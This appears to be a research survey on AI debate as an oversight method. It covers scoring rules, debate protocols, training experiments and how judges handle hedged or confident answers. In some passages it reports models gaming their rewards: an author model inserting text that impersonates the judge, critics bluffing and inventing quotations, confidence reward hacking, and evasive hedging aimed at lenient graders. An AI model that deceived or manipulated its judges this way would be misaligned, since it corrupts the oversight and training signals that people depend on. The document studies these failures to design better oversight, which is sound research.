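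Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater lost if a single lie was proven against it. They reasoned that honesty is the best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time under this assumption. But they worried that a system might struggle to learn that strategy. Early in training, both debaters will make false claims, and a judge who only separates perfect honesty from everything else may not reward a debater for cutting its false claims from ten to two.

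A reply to the post suggested that the problem may be less serious than it looks, because the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first. If the judge checks one random claim from each side, it will catch a debater with three false claims in ten 30% of the time, and a debater with one in ten 10% of the time. The reply added that this depends on how judges treat debaters who attack errors that don't matter.

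### Making honest probabilities pay

If a debater states how likely its answer is to be right, the reward has to make it worthwhile to state the real figure. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, one of the simplest, is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability *r* and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. A debater that really believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

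*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The debater can't change the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when *r* = *p*, so the debater does best by stating the probability it actually believes. This depends on squaring the distance, as the table shows for a debater that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected penalty without squaring |
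|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without squaring, the debater does best by claiming to be certain. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used in their reading-comprehension debates is also proper.

Converting the penalties into a win and a loss removes the incentive to report honestly. Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be right, and one debater says 90% while the other says 99%. The exaggerator will be closer to the outcome, and so win, 90% of the time. If each debater instead receives its opponent's penalty minus its own, the honest one gains 0.0081 per debate on average, because the expected penalties are 0.09 for the honest debater and 0.0981 for the exaggerator.

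A proper scoring rule also needs an outcome, and in oversight the only one available is often the judge's final ruling. A debater scored against that ruling does best by stating the probability that the judge will accept its answer, which may be much higher than the probability that the answer is right. When the outcome is a partial score, the debater does best by stating the expected score. A figure of 0.6 could then mean that the debater is sure its answer is 60% right, or that it sees a 60% chance of being entirely right and a 40% chance of being entirely wrong.

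### When small errors leave the main answer intact

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, replaced right and wrong with a measure of how far each answer deviates from the truth. For a restaurant recommendation, it could be how disappointed the diner would be. They then studied a simplified game in which the true answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a list of facts about the world. Each debater states a number, and the two take turns revealing facts, always truthfully, while the judge updates an estimate *e*. If the answers are *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's reward is

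|*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|

If the judge's final estimate is 0.7 and the debaters answered 0.6 and 0.9, the first debater earns 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the second loses 0.1. This is the difference rule again, with the judge's final estimate used in place of the truth.

If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal, the debate ends in the true answer, since either side can reveal them all. One extra fact can make the error as large as possible. Suppose the answer is 1 only if four facts all hold, they do all hold, and each debater can reveal two. The honest debater reveals two of them, and the judge gives each remaining fact an even chance, so its estimate is 0.25. The opponent can keep the estimate there by revealing unrelated facts. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more evidence than the other. Debates can also fail when each new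 fact could reverse the answer, or when one side keeps raising plausible problems that the other side needs several turns to explain away.

Errors stay small when each fact matters less than the one before. Suppose each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact, and the first fact can move the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and so on. After *N* rounds, the error is at most 1/2^*k*, where *k* is √*N* rounded down, so after 16 rounds it is at most 1/16. The paper also suggests reversing the speaking order as a practical check. If this changes the rewards much, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

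These debaters know every fact, but real debaters may not be able to check every part of an argument. One of them could split a false claim into many plausible subclaims, only one of which is false, so that neither side can find the error. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which one debater, the prover, splits up the claim, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of saying which one is false. Both earn rewards in every round. In one step of the proof, a prover that obfuscates again can cause an error of at most 1/*q*² in the estimator's probability for each subclaim, where *q* is the number of subclaims. With ten subclaims, this is 0.01 each and 0.1 in total. Such errors do no harm if the main answer is stable, meaning it doesn't change when the subclaims' probabilities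 shift slightly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what stability requires with an author who claims that most published papers on a topic support an assumption. If the author says two thirds of the papers support it, the claim is false only if many of those papers are misreported, and a few random checks will probably find one. But if the author says 50 out of 99 do, a single misreported paper is enough to make the claim false.

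| The author's claim | Fewest false subclaims that overturn it | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is needed | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree, and a majority is needed | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 papers agree, and all are needed | 1 | 1% | 99 |

The sensitivity, written *ρ*, is the smallest total weight the critic can spread across the subclaims so that every set of errors that would overturn the main claim weighs at least 1. Mathematicians call this fractional block sensitivity. In the first row, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the main claim is false and the critic picks a subclaim at random in proportion to these weights, it finds a false one at least 1/*ρ* of the time.

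In the debate, the author splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic either shows that the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit *ρ*, which makes the author lose at once, or picks a subclaim at random. The author then splits that subclaim, and so on for *d* levels, until a person judges one small statement. A false claim fails in at least 1/*ρ*^*d* of runs. With a limit of 4 and three levels, that is one run in 64, so 200 runs would expose it about 96% of the time. If each claim were split into 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 statements.

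Honest play is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover–estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over many questions and only if the estimator finds the right reply to the prover's particular strategy. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgment is through questions put to the judge.

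Their restriction can make an author lose with a correct answer if the answer depends on too many details. Answer A about Challenger needs three details to be right, so its sensitivity is 3, which is within the limit of 4. A hundred-step proof that needs every step has a sensitivity of 100, so its author would lose even if the proof were perfect. The verdict concerns only the main claim. An author who reported 66 supporting papers when there were really 55 could win or lose depending on which papers the critic picked, although the main claim is true. The mathematics also assumes that the final judge is correct. If the judge misjudged 5% of papers and one adverse ruling were enough to lose, an honest author would fail a check of ten papers about 40% of the time.

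Training may not find the strategies that are best according to these proofs. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play prover–estimator games on long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers. The rewards closely matched the theory, but the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Li and colleagues expect their own protocol to be easier to train because a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on its opponent's, but they report no training experiments.

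### Google DeepMind's training runs

The strongest evidence that debate can produce a useful training reward comes from a simpler game. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

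One copy of the model, the author, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, wrote a critique. Both could reason privately at length, but the judge saw only their final text. The researchers had the judge rule on each debate eight times. The author's reward *r* was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes gave the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the same judge's votes without a critic, and another on whether its final answers matched the known answers.

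| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The two-point gain is based on pooled results from three runs without a critic and four with one. The paper acknowledges that its reported 99.9% probability that debate was better is too high, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

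Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. The author learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would benefit from a method that doesn't require them to stop training at the right moment.

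The critic had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, though at 150 the critic turned to bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. A short limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. The limit didn't make the critic honest. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but they stopped doing so as training went on because they were rewarded only for rejections. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, since they keep only the author's first answer at deployment. Wells and colleagues' critic had learned similar habits, but in their runs the judge became less accurate.

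Other forms of verdict did worse. The author learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it ruled on each separately, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Early debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. These experiments were preliminary, but they are evidence against the idea that comparing answers makes a judge harder to fool.

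The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. A critic improved this judge's rulings, and letting the author reply to the critic improved them further. The extra reply made no difference with the standard judge. The weak judge's critic often bluffed, and even invented quotations from the solution.

In another experiment, the researchers used the known answers to train only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for that directly, but it learned slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic could therefore recognise errors better than it could convince the judge of them.

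The study did not test partial credit. The instructions told the judge to rule only on the final answer, which software could match against the known one. A solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning counted as right, and a slip in the last of ten steps was enough to make one wrong. A reward of 0.75 meant that the judge had voted for the author six times out of eight, not that three quarters of the solution was correct. Grading only the final answer also made some rulings harder, because when the critic exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues want to try less clear-cut tasks next, possibly replacing the known answers with rulings from a more powerful judge that is not used in training.

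### People, models and panels as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, compares human judges with model judges on science and technology questions that most people know little about. In the human experiments, 507 participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers required each debater to stick to a general position because they worried that models trained to be truthful would end up making the same claim in different words.

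Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy after consultancy was 48.8%, slightly lower than before. The participants started below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced people with correct and mistaken beliefs about the general topic. Even after debate, 57.6% is a poor score on a choice between two statements, and a reward based on such verdicts would often be wrong.

The results for models are more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. When their instructions gave half of them a false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other proprietary models showed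 no clear gain.

Panels of people did better than individuals. After debate, a majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help. In one pooled sample of individual judgments, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A verdict that records only the chosen statement omits this information about confidence.

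Neither kind of voting significantly improved panels of models. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In three-judge panels of copies, judges abandoned a minority view 25.8% of the time when it was correct and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. The eight votes in Google DeepMind's study also came from a single model, so they share any error it makes consistently.

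### Measuring whether truth pays

A judge can be accurate without giving the debaters any reason to be truthful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that believes whatever a single AI argues. If the AI chooses the right answer 90% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time, but the AI would get the same reward for lying.

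They propose measuring the incentive directly. In one run, the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge gives that answer a probability of *p*(true). In a separate run, it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that one *p*(false). The agent score difference is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their logarithms is 0.29. The probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from different conversations. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. In their experiments, the researchers used a version based on the Brier score, because logarithms become infinite when a probability reaches 0. That version simplifies to twice the gap between the two probabilities, or 0.4 in this example.

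They tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and several stronger models arguing, some with a calculator. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. Consultancy gave truth a smaller advantage than a judge working alone did, apparently because the consultant could manipulate the judge in conversation. The test was small and the problems were easy. The models also lied because they were told to, and they may not lie the way a trained system would.

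The measure also assumes one true answer and one false one. To cover partial correctness, a developer could compare the rewards for answers of several quality levels. Against an opponent whose answer deserves a score of 0.9, a noiseless winner-takes-all verdict gives the same reward to an answer that deserves 0.8 as to one that deserves 0.1, so the comparison would show no incentive to improve from 0.1 to 0.8.

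### Letting an answer stand until a criticism succeeds

All these verdicts require the judge to assess a whole answer or at least a whole claim. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires less of the judge by counting an answer as correct unless a critic finds a specific fault that the judge can confirm. A judge that cannot check a fifty-page proof might still be able to check a counterexample to one of its steps.

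A critic can allege that the answer contains an error, that the question itself is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer is too obscure to check. The judge upholds the criticism, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The answer fails if the judge upholds an allegation of error or obscurity. If the question is faulty, or the judge can't decide, nobody wins and the episode doesn't count. The other verdicts in this section lack this protection against punishing a debater for a bad question.

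The researchers used the rule to rank eight models on mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions and answered one another's. Models not involved in a dispute judged the criticisms, and people with advanced degrees decided when those judges disagreed. The ranking of problem-solvers broadly agreed with the models' results on established mathematics tests. Replacing the human judges with GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the group, barely changed the ranking.

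A surviving answer may still be wrong because the critics may have missed an error. A stronger model checked 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 4.2% of them contradicted each other. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of frontier models. The low rate for frontier models is encouraging, but this check can't detect errors that both answers share.

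The rule gives no partial credit, so an answer fails if it has one confirmed error that matters. Purely stylistic faults don't count. C would fail because of the booster. A would probably pass despite omitting the faulty design, because an omission counts only if it prevents the judge from checking the answer. D makes no clear error, but a critic could call it obscure, since "possibly a seal" gives the judge nothing definite to check.

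## Hedged, vague and multiple answers

Answer D about Challenger, "Something went wrong with the propulsion system, possibly a seal", is hard to attack because it claims so little. The debater who gave it may be unsure what failed, or may have learned that judges rarely mark such answers wrong. The judge sees the same words either way, so the rules have to keep debaters from gaining by being evasive without punishing those who don't know.

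### Four kinds of hedge

| Hedge | Example | Honest if | Evasive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "Possibly a seal in the right booster" | the debater has that doubt | the debater says "possibly" about everything |
| General answer | "A fault in the propulsion system" | the debater knows the system but not the part | the debater has a view about the part and hides it |
| List of alternatives | "The right booster or the left" | the evidence fits both | the second item is there as insurance |
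| Condition | "The left booster, if the photographs are labelled correctly" | the labels are in doubt and the debater says so at the start | the debater uses the labels to escape after losing |

An honest hedge reflects what the debater believes and would disappear if the debater knew more, whereas an evasive hedge would remain because it is meant to earn credit in more cases. The judge can't see the debater's beliefs, but it can ask what discovery would make the answer wrong. An honest debater who gave answer D could reply that a broken wing would make D wrong, and admit that it can't tell a booster fault from an engine fault. An evasive debater has a reason not to rule out even a broken wing.

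A general answer is sometimes the best an honest system can give. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when "Sometime in autumn" would have been justified.

Over many questions, a developer can compare how often a debater's hedged and unhedged answers are right. If its "possibly" answers are right as often as its unhedged ones, the judge can't use the word to tell which answers are more likely to be correct.

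### When a hedge pays

Suppose a debater gives P a 60% chance of being right and Q a 40% chance. Answering P scores 0.6 on average. Answering "P or Q" scores 1 if the judge gives it full credit and 0.5 if the judge gives it half credit, so committing to P is better only when "P or Q" gets less than 0.6 credit.

A hedge has a higher expected score than the best committed answer when its credit, multiplied by the chance that it is true, exceeds the chance that the committed answer is right. If the judge divides the credit by the number of alternatives, a list's expected score is the average of their probabilities. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so a list never has a higher expected score than the most likely answer alone, and the two scores are equal only when all the alternatives are equally likely.

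The same calculation applies to general answers. A debater who is certain that a booster seal failed, and 60% sure that it was in the right-hand booster, does better by answering "a booster seal failed" whenever that answer scores more than 0.6. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a grader called FactForm. If the evidence it retrieves doesn't settle the matter, FactForm starts from a score of 0.85 for an answer less specific than the reference answer. It starts from 0.25 for an answer that offers several candidates. These scores are reasonable for measuring systems, which is what FactForm was built to do, but a system trained on them would learn to give general answers and avoid lists.

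Abstaining is the extreme hedge. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one −*c*, and "I don't know" 0. A debater whose answer has a chance *p* of being right expects *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The threshold is 0.5 for *c* = 1, 0.75 for *c* = 3 and 0.9 for *c* = 9. With a penalty of *c* = 1, the debater who is 60% sure of P has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and should answer. With *c* = 3, its expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

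If the debater can invoke a condition later, it can abstain after seeing the result. At *c* = 1, if the debater can cancel half its losses by pointing to mislabelled photographs, its expected reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The judge can remove this advantage by ruling on the condition before the argument starts, or by treating it as part of the claim.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

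Most tests of language models set *c* to 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the system believes, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than the zero for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but its scale could still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

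Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question so that a system can decide whether to guess. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests this on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered with and without a consistency check. With the check, the model wrote two answers and abstained if they disagreed. When the stated penalty was zero, it picked the better answer instead of abstaining.

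| Model | Rules unstated, no penalty | Rules stated, no penalty | Rules stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The arrows run from the score without the check to the score with it. In the first column, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that reduces errors. The same developer would adopt the method when the question includes the rules.

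Stating the rules did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. But they had not been trained under these rules, whereas a debater in training would have many chances to learn the threshold.

### A cautious debater against a confident one

The threshold is right only if "I don't know" always earns 0. In a zero-sum debate where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, a debater who abstains while its opponent answers usually loses and gets −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Any chance of winning is better than that, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0. Proposer–critic debate has the same problem if the judge rejects every abstention, because the proposer then has nothing to lose by guessing.

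A debater that admits doubt about its answer may also lose to one that doesn't. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on an earlier generation of models. The researchers took pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, and added phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct response, for three of the five judges.

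| Judge | Neither hedged | Only the correct one hedged | Only the wrong one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

Suppose the debater is 60% sure of P and the opponent flatly asserts Q. With Llama 3 70B as judge, the debater wins 58% of the time by stating P flatly (0.6 × 0.885 + 0.4 × 0.115) and 45% of the time by admitting doubt (0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.045). With GPT-4o, the win rate drops from 59% to 54.5%. Admitting doubt therefore lowers the debater's reward with both judges, though much less with the stronger one. The judges were also slightly less likely to choose a wrong answer that came with an emphatic phrase like "very confidently" than one stated plainly.

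Larger models were generally steadier in these comparisons, but hedging still affected GPT-4o even when it had a reference answer. When it graded GPT-4's correct answers against a reference, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions and 73.7% of the hedged ones. People doing the same task on 100 answers, also with a reference, were right 87.3% of the time on plain versions and 87.0% on hedged ones, so they seem to have ignored the tone.

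*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the bias persisted in the five reward models it tested, including the leader on a standard leaderboard. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When the answer was wrong, all five models preferred the direct version to the hedged one, whereas training for honesty needs the opposite preference.

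Fein and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged the difference, and removed that component before the model gave its score. Each model then tended to score direct answers higher on questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where it ranked them wrongly, which is close to the right behaviour. They did not train a system against the corrected models, and such a system might have found other wordings that the correction missed.

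Developers can also make a judge favor hedging too much. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes an automatically written guide with instructions for a model judge to prefer cautious language on topics it cannot verify and to flag confident falsehoods. The judge can follow the second instruction only if it can identify false claims. If it usually can't, a debater could satisfy the guide by hedging everything.

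Human judges may be less reliable without a reference answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their own answer, AI persuaders were equally convincing for true and false claims. True claims were more convincing only to people who were already confident of the truth. Judges in oversight will often start out unsure, so this study gives little reason to expect them to favor true claims without help.

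Model judges also change their verdicts when persistently challenged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, challenged the verdicts of nine frontier models on tasks such as detecting harmful or AI-written text. Scripted challenges changed 25% to 71% of the verdicts, and a second model that adapted its arguments changed 62% to 91%. Where the researchers knew the right verdict, most changes were away from it. They chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and nobody argued for the original verdict, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a debate.

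An opponent seems to help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they already held, but judges who compared arguments directly rated those that went against a model's beliefs as higher in quality. Neither result isolates the case relevant here, where one side admits doubt and the other doesn't.

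### What graders do with hedges

SimpleQA and its successors have the most explicit rules on hedging. They sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The original grader, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), allows hedging and guessing as long as the response fully contains the reference answer and nothing incorrect or contradictory. A response that lists alternatives could therefore be graded correct, because an answer like "the right booster or the left" contains the reference answer and nothing false.

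Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for weaknesses in the original grader by running it ten times on each response and reading the cases where its grades varied most, which included soft refusals and hedges. Their revised grader accepts a list of candidate answers only if the response eventually settles on one and that one is right. If the response never settles on one, it is graded as not attempted. A wrong answer is graded as incorrect even if it is hedged, as in "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James."

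The revised rules grade a vague number as not attempted. If the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000, then "113k" is incorrect, while "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are not attempted. The rules are also more lenient on an incomplete answer that admits the gap. Answering only "Malia" when asked for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters is incorrect, but answering "Malia" and adding that you are unsure about the other counts as not attempted. With a penalty for errors, that admission would be worth *c*.

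Other graders use different rules. Under one instruction in *Cortex* (2026), an incomplete answer counts as incorrect and an answer "too vague to make a factual claim" counts as not attempted. Answer D could be graded either way, since it makes a claim but omits most of what the question asks. The two grades earn different rewards when errors are penalized.

### Committing to an answer before the argument

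The simplest defence is to have each debater write a short answer before the argument begins and to judge only that answer. Kenton and colleagues did something similar in their mathematics runs, where the judge ruled on one final answer. Fixing the answer in advance stops debaters from listing several answers or adding most conditions later. The judge also has to decide whether the debater gave an answer at all, which model graders do fairly consistently. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice, each grader's two runs mostly agreed on whether a response gave an answer, but agreed much less on whether it was coarser than the reference or only partly matched it.

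An honest debater who is 60% sure of P has to write P. It can explain its doubts in the argument, but its written answer looks the same as if it were 99% sure. If the debater may also write "I don't know", the rules must not count this as a defeat. They could fix the abstainer's reward at 0 and score the opponent's answer alone, with a penalty if it is wrong. The game would no longer be zero-sum, but a bluffer could not gain just because its opponent was honest.

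### Numbers in place of phrases

A debater can also attach a probability to its answer, which is more exact than "possibly" and easier to score. Proper scoring rules give a debater the best expected score when it states the probability it actually believes, but used alone they can reward a bad answer. Under the Brier penalty, a debater that knowingly gives a wrong answer and states a probability of 0 receives no penalty, whereas one that honestly states 60% for P receives an average penalty of 0.24. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this kind of exploit confidence reward hacking and shows experimentally that it can occur on practical datasets.

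*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained models on a reward that adds a Brier score to a point for being right. A debater that reports its true probability *p* then expects

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This is 0.36 for P, 0.16 for Q and 0 for the answer that is certainly wrong. The debater does best by naming the answer it thinks most likely and giving its real confidence. The training improved both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right.

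This defence is the most attractive one for an honest debater who is unsure, because the debater earns the most by reporting its doubt exactly. However, it depends on reliable grading. In Feng and colleagues' pilot, exact match rejected 42% of the correct answers. Under such a grader, a debater certain of every answer would score best by stating only 58% confidence. The researchers also used exact match to choose among several ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. With the adjustments that looked best, a system that used only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than with the unadjusted confidence, and rejected only 8 more wrong ones.

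A confident opponent can also distort the outcome. Suppose an honest debater puts 60% on P, a bluffer puts 95% on Q, and each receives the other's Brier penalty minus its own. If the answers are scored against the truth and Q is right 40% of the time, their average penalties are 0.24 and 0.54, so the honest debater comes out ahead. If they are scored against the judge's ruling, the bluffer comes out ahead once the judge sides with Q more than about 67% of the time. Hiding the probabilities until after the ruling would at least keep the judge from being swayed by them.

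Some evidence suggests that stated confidence sways debaters. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed. Neither ever stated a confidence below 60%, and both tended to yield more to arguments that came with higher confidence. High confidence did not always win, however, as the debates corrected 577 first answers that were wrong despite a stated confidence above 90%. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) likewise concludes that when models disagree, which one states higher confidence strongly influences the result. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training debaters to state accurate probabilities and to use each other's, because a model may ignore a well-calibrated number or respond to it badly. Debaters competing for a reward have more reason to exaggerate their confidence than these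 debaters, who cooperate to reach an answer.

### Required detail and smaller credit for lists

The question can require the part, its location and the cause, as in the earlier Challenger checklist. An honest debater who is certain about the seal and the cold but only 60% sure which booster it was has to guess the location or leave it blank. If the judge scores each field separately, with 1 for a right entry, −*c* for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, the debater can give exact answers for the fields it knows.

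| Penalty *c* | Expected reward with a guess at the booster | Expected reward with a blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2 |

The method must let the debater leave blanks, because otherwise the required level of detail forces it to invent whatever it doesn't know. It must also penalize wrong entries, or the debater still has an incentive to invent. This requires a judge that can tell which entries are wrong.

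Reducing the credit for lists takes less work. Dividing the credit by the number of alternatives is enough to stop debaters from adding answers as insurance, as the earlier calculation showed. An honest debater loses little reward under this rule, but it has less reason to mention Q, which may be useful to someone deciding what to investigate next. Letting the debater put 60% on P and 40% on Q would keep that information. Developers also have to limit the rule to rival answers, because a debater who names both the kiosk and the bookshop as places to buy an Italian newspaper isn't hedging.

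### Separate marks for accuracy and informativeness

A judge could instead score separately how often a system's answers are right and what share of questions it answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does this for factual questions, reporting overall accuracy, accuracy on attempted questions, and the share of questions a model didn't attempt. It notes that overall accuracy favours guessing, while accuracy on attempted questions favours hedging.

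Haas and colleagues' results show how much a single mark can hide.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |

o4-mini has higher overall accuracy than the other model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. The two have almost the same F1 score, which here balances overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. If each error subtracted one point, o4-mini would score −50.5 per 100 questions and the other model −5.8.

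F1 also rewards a lot of guessing. If a system gets a share *C* of all questions right and attempts a share *A*, its F1 is 2*C*/(1 + *A*). One more attempt raises F1 on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 0.5 should therefore guess whenever it is more than 25% sure of an answer.

When accuracy and informativeness have separate marks, an honest debater who is unsure can abstain and keep a good accuracy record. Training has to combine the two marks into one reward, and the weight the developer puts on informativeness determines how confident a debater must be before guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

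## Claims whose meaning shifts when challenged

Answer D about Challenger is vague, but its meaning stays the same throughout a debate. A debater can also equivocate, using one phrase in two senses and switching between them depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacks. An honest opponent who knows exactly what is wrong can still lose, because the judge has to notice that the meaning has changed.

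### Debaters who would not be pinned down

Barnes and colleagues ran into equivocation while developing their debate rules. In their first debates, two people took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare these verdicts with the workers' answers before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the researchers brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

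The team aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts because it wanted dishonest answers to be at a clear disadvantage, not just a slight statistical one, and because such a large effect is quick to measure. It took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require an understanding of physics but little mathematics. While preparing the dishonest side, the researchers found that several promising questions were underspecified, so a different answer was also reasonable.

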